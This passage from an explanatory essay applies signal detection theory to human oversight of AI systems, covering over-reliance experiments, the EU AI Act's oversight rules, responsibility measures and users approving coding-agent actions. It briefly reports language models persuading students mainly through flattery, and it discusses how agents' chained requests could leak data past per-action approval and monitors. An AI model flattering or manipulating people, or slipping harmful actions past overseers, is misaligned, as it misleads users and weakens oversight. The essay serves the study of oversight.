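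When students had to answer first, misses fell and false alarms did not rise. This looks like a gain in sensitivity, but Kunar found no significant overall change in d′. Students who had answered first missed fewer cancers when the prompt marked the wrong place, but more when it marked the cancer correctly (11% compared with 6%).

Kunar suggests that a late prompt in the wrong place may have persuaded students that they had overlooked something, so they answered "cancer" and were right by luck. If so, late prompts on healthy images should also have caused more false alarms, and they did not. A simpler explanation is that students tended to keep their first answers. Students who had already found the cancer would not be distracted by a prompt elsewhere, and those who had missed it would be less willing to accept a prompt in the right place. They would then have a higher criterion for accepting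 advice, and the prompts could not disturb their search.

On that account, the best timing depends on the software. Answering first led to five more misses per 100 cancers that the software marked correctly, but prevented many more among the others. If the published averages weight the three kinds of prompt equally, it prevented about 14 misses per 100 cancers that the software marked wrongly or not at all. Showing prompts from the start would then be better if the software correctly marked more than about 75% of cancers. If the averages reflect the actual mix of prompts, the break-even point is about 85%. Kunar's software correctly marked 60%. A hospital with better software can't assume that answering first will reduce its misses, especially since students and radiologists may respond to prompts differently.

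Requiring a first answer is one of the techniques called cognitive forcing, which interrupt automatic acceptance by delaying or withholding the AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that these techniques have reduced over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. It also reports that three of them did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The techniques did least for people with a low "need for cognition", who don't enjoy effortful thinking. People given a delay may not use it to think about the case.

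Asking people questions about the advice may help them more than a delay. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about a model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. This would be an increase in sensitivity if they still accepted sound claims just as often.

### Feedback and training

Feedback can teach people how often an adviser is right, which can shift their criterion, or how to recognise its mistakes, which would raise their sensitivity. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback seems to have taught students only how often the model was right. They adjusted their reliance to its record, but whether a particular answer was correct still made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it, unless they had been very confident in their own answer.

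People can also form a view of an adviser before it has any record. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, language models persuaded students 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. A record of good advice also helped language models more than it helped people. The conversations differed, so some of the gap may reflect the models' skill at arguing. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, although it has nothing to do with whether an answer is right. Students with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best.

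Without feedback, people can notice that an AI is getting worse and still use it in the same way later. Peters and Scharlau's participants reported less trust and more distrust after the blocks with many errors, but not after the AI's accuracy first fell from 90% to 75%. By the end of the experiment, when the AI was again right 90% of the time, their trust had not recovered, but their performance with advice had returned to its earlier level, a task d′ of about 2.0. Anyone predicting their use of the AI from trust ratings alone would have expected them to use it less than they did.

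Feedback can improve sensitivity only if something distinguishes right advice from wrong. Li and Steyvers's participants saw a confidence score that did this, and they had 100 trials with feedback to learn what it meant. Jones and colleagues' students had only four conversations to learn from, with a model that argued for both true and false answers. Neither study separated the effect of having such a cue from the effect of feedback. An experiment could do so by showing the same confidence scores to people with and without feedback. It would also indicate whether confidence scores are likely to help in jobs where people rarely find out that the AI was wrong.

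## How far does the framework reach for overseers of AI systems and users of AI assistants?

An overseer checks what an AI system produces and steps in when something is wrong. Langer and colleagues (2024) argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors.

Langer and colleagues point to features of the task, the system and the person that can affect both the overseer's sensitivity and criterion. In earlier experiments, people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare (a feature of the task), informative confidence scores helped people recognise an AI's mistakes (the system), and experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did (the person).

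Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four things an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. Signal detection theory mostly concerns knowledge of the situation. An overseer with a high d′ still can't prevent harm if the stop button doesn't work.

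Even a well-informed overseer may have little to add. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital AI, DocBot, that is right in 90% of cases and is overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. It raises the question of how often the doctors could tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones. If we assume that there are two equally common diagnoses and that the doctors' errors are unrelated to DocBot's, the contingent criterion model predicts that doctors who used DocBot as well as possible would correct about 32% of its errors and overturn just under 2% of its correct diagnoses. This would raise accuracy from 90% to almost 92%. If the doctors shifted their criterion only half as far as they should, accuracy would fall slightly below 90%.

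### Why unfair outputs are harder to catch

An overseer can sometimes tell that a single output is inaccurate, but may need to see many outputs to tell that a system is unfair. Suppose an AI shortlists 50% of male applicants and 40% of equally qualified female applicants. A recruiter who sees it reject one woman learns almost nothing about whether it is unfair, because it also rejects half of the men.

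The recruiter could instead treat a whole batch of applicants as one case and compare the two shortlisting rates. The signal is bias in the system, and the noise is the gap that would arise by chance if the system shortlisted 45% of each group. For someone who counts perfectly, d′ is about 0.7 with 25 men and 25 women, 1.4 with 100 of each, and 2.8 with 400 of each. Sensitivity grows only with the square root of the batch size. A firm that receives 25 applications a year from a small minority would need 16 years to collect 400.

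For this reason, *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone examines data from days or weeks and may have the system retrained. Group fairness is mainly a task for systemic oversight, where the overseer can see a pattern of unfair treatment across groups. This does not help the applicants whom the system rejects before the pattern is clear.

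People also disagree about what counts as unfair. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and the AI shortlists exactly those 100 people. It treats qualified men and women alike but shortlists 60% of the men and 40% of the women. An overseer who objects scores a hit if fairness means equal shortlisting rates, and a false alarm if it means equal treatment of the qualified. The overseer's d′ therefore cannot be calculated until someone chooses a standard, as Langer and colleagues recognise.

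Choosing a standard for correct decisions makes the signal detection calculation possible, but it doesn't settle who should choose the standard. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a company that sells hiring software and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. They ask whether an overseer at the firm using the software would have to accept that interpretation of fairness. They also warn that the standard may change over time, which makes it hard to prove that an overseer relied too much on the AI.

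Researchers often describe judgments of discrimination in terms of sensitivity and bias, but *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) presents its analysis as a first step toward measuring these concepts.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Article 14 requires developers to provide these systems in a way that lets overseers do five things. The table's left column paraphrases the five from the European Commission's *Article 14*, and the right column gives the nearest idea in signal detection theory.

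| What the overseer must be able to do | Nearest idea |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Sensitivity, and knowing how often the system errs |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Criterion |
| Interpret its output correctly | Sensitivity |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Power to act on the judgment |
| Interrupt the system or stop it safely | Power to act on the judgment |

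Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. It mentions over-reliance but not the opposite error of overriding sound outputs. Awareness of over-reliance may do little to reduce it, since the sceptical instruction that Peters and Scharlau tested hardly changed how much wrong advice people accepted.

The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a street camera. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person confirms 90% of correct matches and 30% of wrong ones, and their errors are unrelated, both will confirm 81% of the correct matches and 9% of the wrong ones. Their joint d′ is 2.22, compared with 1.81 for one person, and c moves from −0.38 to +0.23. The rule therefore prevents many wrong identifications but causes more correct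 matches to be missed, a trade-off legislators may have wanted. The benefit shrinks if a blurred image misleads both people in the same way.

These requirements do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to help developers comply, the one on quality management.

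### What should a test of oversight measure?

Without a standard for oversight, regulators could use a checklist or test whether overseers catch errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. It is cheap, but a firm could satisfy every item and still have an overseer who misses errors. In an empirical test, researchers would record whether overseers detected and overrode bad outputs while monitoring a system for a set period. Such tests need time and expertise, and firms might have to repeat them whenever the system or the staff changed.

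The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, also looks to results, defining effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany went further and proposed specific measures, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report:

| What to assess | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| The organisation | Documentation, overall success, costs |
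| The overseers | Knowledge, motivation, efficiency, mental load |
| The AI system | Performance with and without oversight |
| The tools that support overseers | Interpretability, how well they help detect problems |
| Interventions | Time to resolution, agreement with protocols |

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of the same seminar, adds conditions to check before blaming the overseer. Relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also have the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible. The paper provides a template for documenting these conditions and applies it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template showed that two official overseers might each leave the problem to the other.

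Any test of overseers should count the sound outputs they reject, because an overseer who rejects everything will catch every error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* accounts for this in its most demanding goal, "synergy", which requires people to intervene on errors and to trust the system when it is working well.

Comparing performance with and without oversight captures both kinds of mistake, but it needs a lot of data when errors are rare. If an AI errs on 2% of outputs and oversight cuts that to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 outputs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Someone would also have to establish the right answer for each output.

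### How much does the overseer contribute?

A person may be formally in charge of a decision that the machine has effectively made. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure the human share, with autonomous weapons as their main example. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no decision that comes out "yes" with probability x, the entropy is

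h(x) = −x log₂(x) − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The person's responsibility is then

responsibility = (uncertainty about the decision for someone who knows the aid's output) / (uncertainty for someone who doesn't)

A person who always copies the aid gets 0%, because their decisions can be predicted from its output, while a person whose decisions are unrelated to that output gets 100%.

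The radiologist in the running example recalled 100 of 200 patients, so an outsider who knew only that would have 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given patient was recalled. The radiologist recalled 85 of the 100 patients the software flagged and 15 of the 100 it didn't. Knowing the software's output therefore reduces the uncertainty to h(0.85) = h(0.15) = 0.61 bits, so the radiologist's responsibility is 61%.

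Researchers can also predict responsibility before anyone uses the aid. They start with the d′ of the person and of the aid, the frequency of signals and the stakes. The best-criterion rule gives the person's criterion after each output of the aid, which determines how often the person should say "yes" in each case. Researchers then put these rates into the formula. For DocBot's doctors, under the same assumptions as before, the predicted responsibility is about 27%.

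In an experiment reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 60 students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. The researchers varied how much the lengths of defective and intact items overlapped, giving half of the students a d′ of 1 and the other half a d′ of 2.3. Each student judged 100 items with a weaker classification system and 100 with a stronger one.

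| Student's d′ | System's d′ | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Best joint d′ | Actual joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model predicted behaviour well except when weaker students used the stronger system. Their best policy was to overrule it on fewer than 2 items in 100. They overruled it far more often, and their joint d′ with the system fell below the system's own.

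A larger human contribution can therefore mean worse oversight, because the measure reflects how far decisions depart from the aid's output, whether or not the departures are wise. If the radiologist had overruled the software at random on 15% of scans, responsibility would still have been 61%, but accuracy would have been 71% instead of 85%, below the 80% that the software achieved alone. A regulator who set a minimum level of responsibility could end up requiring harmful overrides, so the measure is more useful for identifying roles in which the human can contribute little.

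*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* extends the approach to past events, with one measure for the person's average contribution and two for a single interaction. Applying these measures to real systems requires assuming that the person and system behaved consistently over time and that the available record is typical. Monthly updates to an AI would make it harder to assume consistent behavior.

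### Answers that contain many claims

Signal detection theory fits oversight reasonably well when each output is either right or wrong. It is harder to apply to AI assistants, which answer open questions and carry out tasks. The AI Act does not require private users of these assistants to act as overseers, but they still have to decide what to believe.

The earlier experiments with clinical recommendations and reasoning puzzles showed that people miss many of a language model's errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgments with help from an AI that they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is difficult to give such judges meaningful assistance. Missed errors also matter to developers, who use human judgments to train models, because a model can learn to repeat them.

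The clinical recommendations and puzzle answers were single items to accept or reject, but an assistant's answer to an ordinary question may contain ten claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, only about 60% of answers will be free of errors. Scoring whole answers as right or wrong would put an answer with one wrong date in the same class as one that is wrong throughout.

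Researchers can instead score each claim separately, as Son and Bolton did with film recommendations. This shows which parts of an answer people believe and why long answers are so hard to check. Suppose a user judges claims with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion (c = 0). The user will accept 77% of correct claims but reject at least one claim in 92% of entirely correct ten-claim answers. The user must lower c to −1.5 to reduce that 92% to 12%, and will then catch only 23% of wrong claims.

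Claims in the same answer are not independent observations. A reader who finds one mistake may start to doubt everything else, which shifts the criterion partway through. If judgments within an answer have a correlation of 0.3, then 1,000 claims from 100 answers carry about as much information as 270 separate ones. Someone must also decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and how much each matters. Scoring individual claims can also miss omissions, since an answer that fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction may contain no false claim.

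### Answers that are partly right

A claim can also be roughly right, or right but misleading. The fuzzy signal detection theory of Parasuraman and colleagues allows for this by giving each case a degree of "signal", s, between 0 and 1, and each response a degree of "yes", r, on the same scale. One judgment can then be partly a hit and partly a false alarm:

- hit = the smaller of s and r
- miss = s − r, if s is larger
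- false alarm = r − s, if r is larger
- correct rejection = the smaller of 1 − s and 1 − r

If an answer is 0.7 correct (s = 0.7) and the user's acceptance is 0.9, the judgment counts as 0.7 of a hit, 0.2 of a false alarm and 0.1 of a correct rejection. The hit rate is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of the s values, and the false alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of the 1 − s values.

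Scoring correctness and acceptance by degree uses information that a yes-or-no score discards, but the resulting d′ can mislead. Suppose three answers are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2 correct, and a user gives each an acceptance of 0.6 without reading them. The hit rate is 1.4/1.9 = 74% and the false alarm rate is 0.4/1.1 = 36%, so d′ is 0.98, even though the user did not distinguish between the answers. With graded cases, a d′ of zero no longer marks chance performance. Researchers would need to compare each score with the score the same responses would get if shuffled among the answers.

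The method also requires someone to score how correct an answer is. Two experts may agree on what is wrong with an answer and still disagree about whether it is 0.7 or 0.4 correct.

### When nobody knows the right answer

To calculate a hit rate, researchers need to know which answers were right. A company that uses an AI assistant to summarise contracts usually doesn't know which summaries are right, and finding out would mean having lawyers redo the work.

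Planting known errors makes it possible to estimate a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. The estimate can then be used to work out roughly how many real errors remain. If the reviewer has found 35 real errors and catches them at the same rate, they have probably missed about 15.

That estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. If the reviewer catches only 35% of the real errors, there were originally 100 and 65 remain. Real errors may well be harder to notice, because a language model's mistakes tend to fit into the surrounding text, whereas a planted error may clash with it. Testers can make planted errors more realistic by using mistakes the model has made, but they can only collect mistakes that somebody has already noticed.

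Planting errors also makes them more common, which encourages reviewers to object more readily, so a test with many planted errors may overstate the share they would catch in ordinary work. To count needless objections, the tester also needs passages known to be correct. Testers cannot confidently plant an error in a forecast, or in an answer to a question on which experts disagree, because nobody knows what the correct version would be.

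### Paying for better evidence

In the standard theory, the observer receives some evidence and chooses a criterion. A person using an assistant can get more evidence by opening a source, running the code or asking a colleague. Sensitivity then depends partly on how much effort the person chooses to spend.

Adding a cost of checking to the model shows when that effort is worthwhile. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs an hour, doing the task without the assistant takes 20 minutes, and a check reliably reveals whether the answer is right. Each error the user catches saves 40 minutes. Checking every answer is better than accepting every answer if

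time per check < (chance that the answer is wrong) × 40 minutes

If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than two minutes. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is 24 seconds. As assistants improve, it makes sense to check them less, unless the errors that remain are more serious.

The user can do better by checking only answers that look suspicious. This requires a second criterion, for deciding whether to accept an answer at once or check it. If a check takes two minutes, the user should check when the chance of an error exceeds 5%. Suppose the assistant is wrong 1% of the time and the user's first impression has a d′ of 1. Under the best policy, the user then checks about 12% of the wrong answers and 1.6% of the right ones. This user will miss seven errors in eight, and a researcher who measured only the final decisions might conclude that the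 user was careless or incompetent.

Experiments can separate ability from effort by recording what people check and how long they take, and by comparing d′ when checking is easy and when it is slow or impossible. Making checks quicker may then raise sensitivity, which fits the earlier finding that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem.

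The calculation is harder to apply when one person does the check and another is harmed by the error. An employee who skips a two-minute check saves their own time, but a mistake may harm a customer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Under such targets, the employee's low sensitivity may be a reasonable response to the employer's incentives. Users may also misjudge how often the assistant is wrong, and a second AI used as a check may make the same mistakes as the first.

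### What an approval rate cannot tell

AI agents raise all of these problems at once because they take actions as well as give answers. A coding agent may ask permission before it runs a command or deletes a file. A developer can easily count how often users say yes, but this acceptance rate has the same weakness as the ones for Ana and Ben.

Suppose Gita and Hugo each receive 10,000 requests from an agent, 100 of which are harmful, and each approves 95%. The numbers are invented.

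| | Harmless requests approved (of 9,900) | Harmful requests approved (of 100) | Approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 9,480 | 20 | 95% | 2.56 | −0.44 |
| Hugo | 9,405 | 95 | 95% | 0 | −1.64 |

Gita stops 80 harmful actions and Hugo stops 5. A very high approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness either, because a user who made no mistakes would approve 99% of these requests, only one percentage point less than a user who never read them.

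The approval rate also depends on which actions the agent asks about. If the developer stops asking permission for 5,000 harmless actions that Gita always approved, her approval rate falls from 95% to 90%, although she treats every remaining request as before. A refusal does not always mean that the user detected a danger, since users may refuse a safe command because they have changed their minds or prefer another method. They may also approve a request, watch what happens and interrupt the agent a minute later, which still counts as an approval.

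Developers could learn more by recording interruptions and reasons for refusal. They could also have users work in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the system, where some requests are harmful by design. The sandbox would let developers estimate both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F), but people may behave differently if they know that nothing real is at risk.

Reading the requests also takes time. At ten seconds each, 10,000 requests take about 28 hours, or 17 minutes for every harmful one. A user who approves without reading may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that preventing the average harm is not worth 17 minutes. Asking only about risky actions would reduce the reading time, but the agent or its developer would then have to recognise which actions are risky, which is another detection problem with its own misses.

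For long tasks, a single request may be the wrong thing to judge. An agent might ask to read a customer file and later ask to send an email. Each request looks harmless, but together they could leak private data. As with unfair hiring, the signal is in the pattern. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approving each action of such an agent "impossible by construction". That is a fair description of an agent that takes thousands of steps without stopping, but too strong for one that pauses before a few important steps.

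The alternative is to monitor the agent and intervene when something looks wrong, which requires a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. An agent can solve a problem correctly in an unfamiliar way, so a monitor that flags everything unfamiliar will produce many false alarms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests that real-time human oversight may not be feasible for systems in which many agents interact, and that developers may need to restrict what the agents can do before releasing them.
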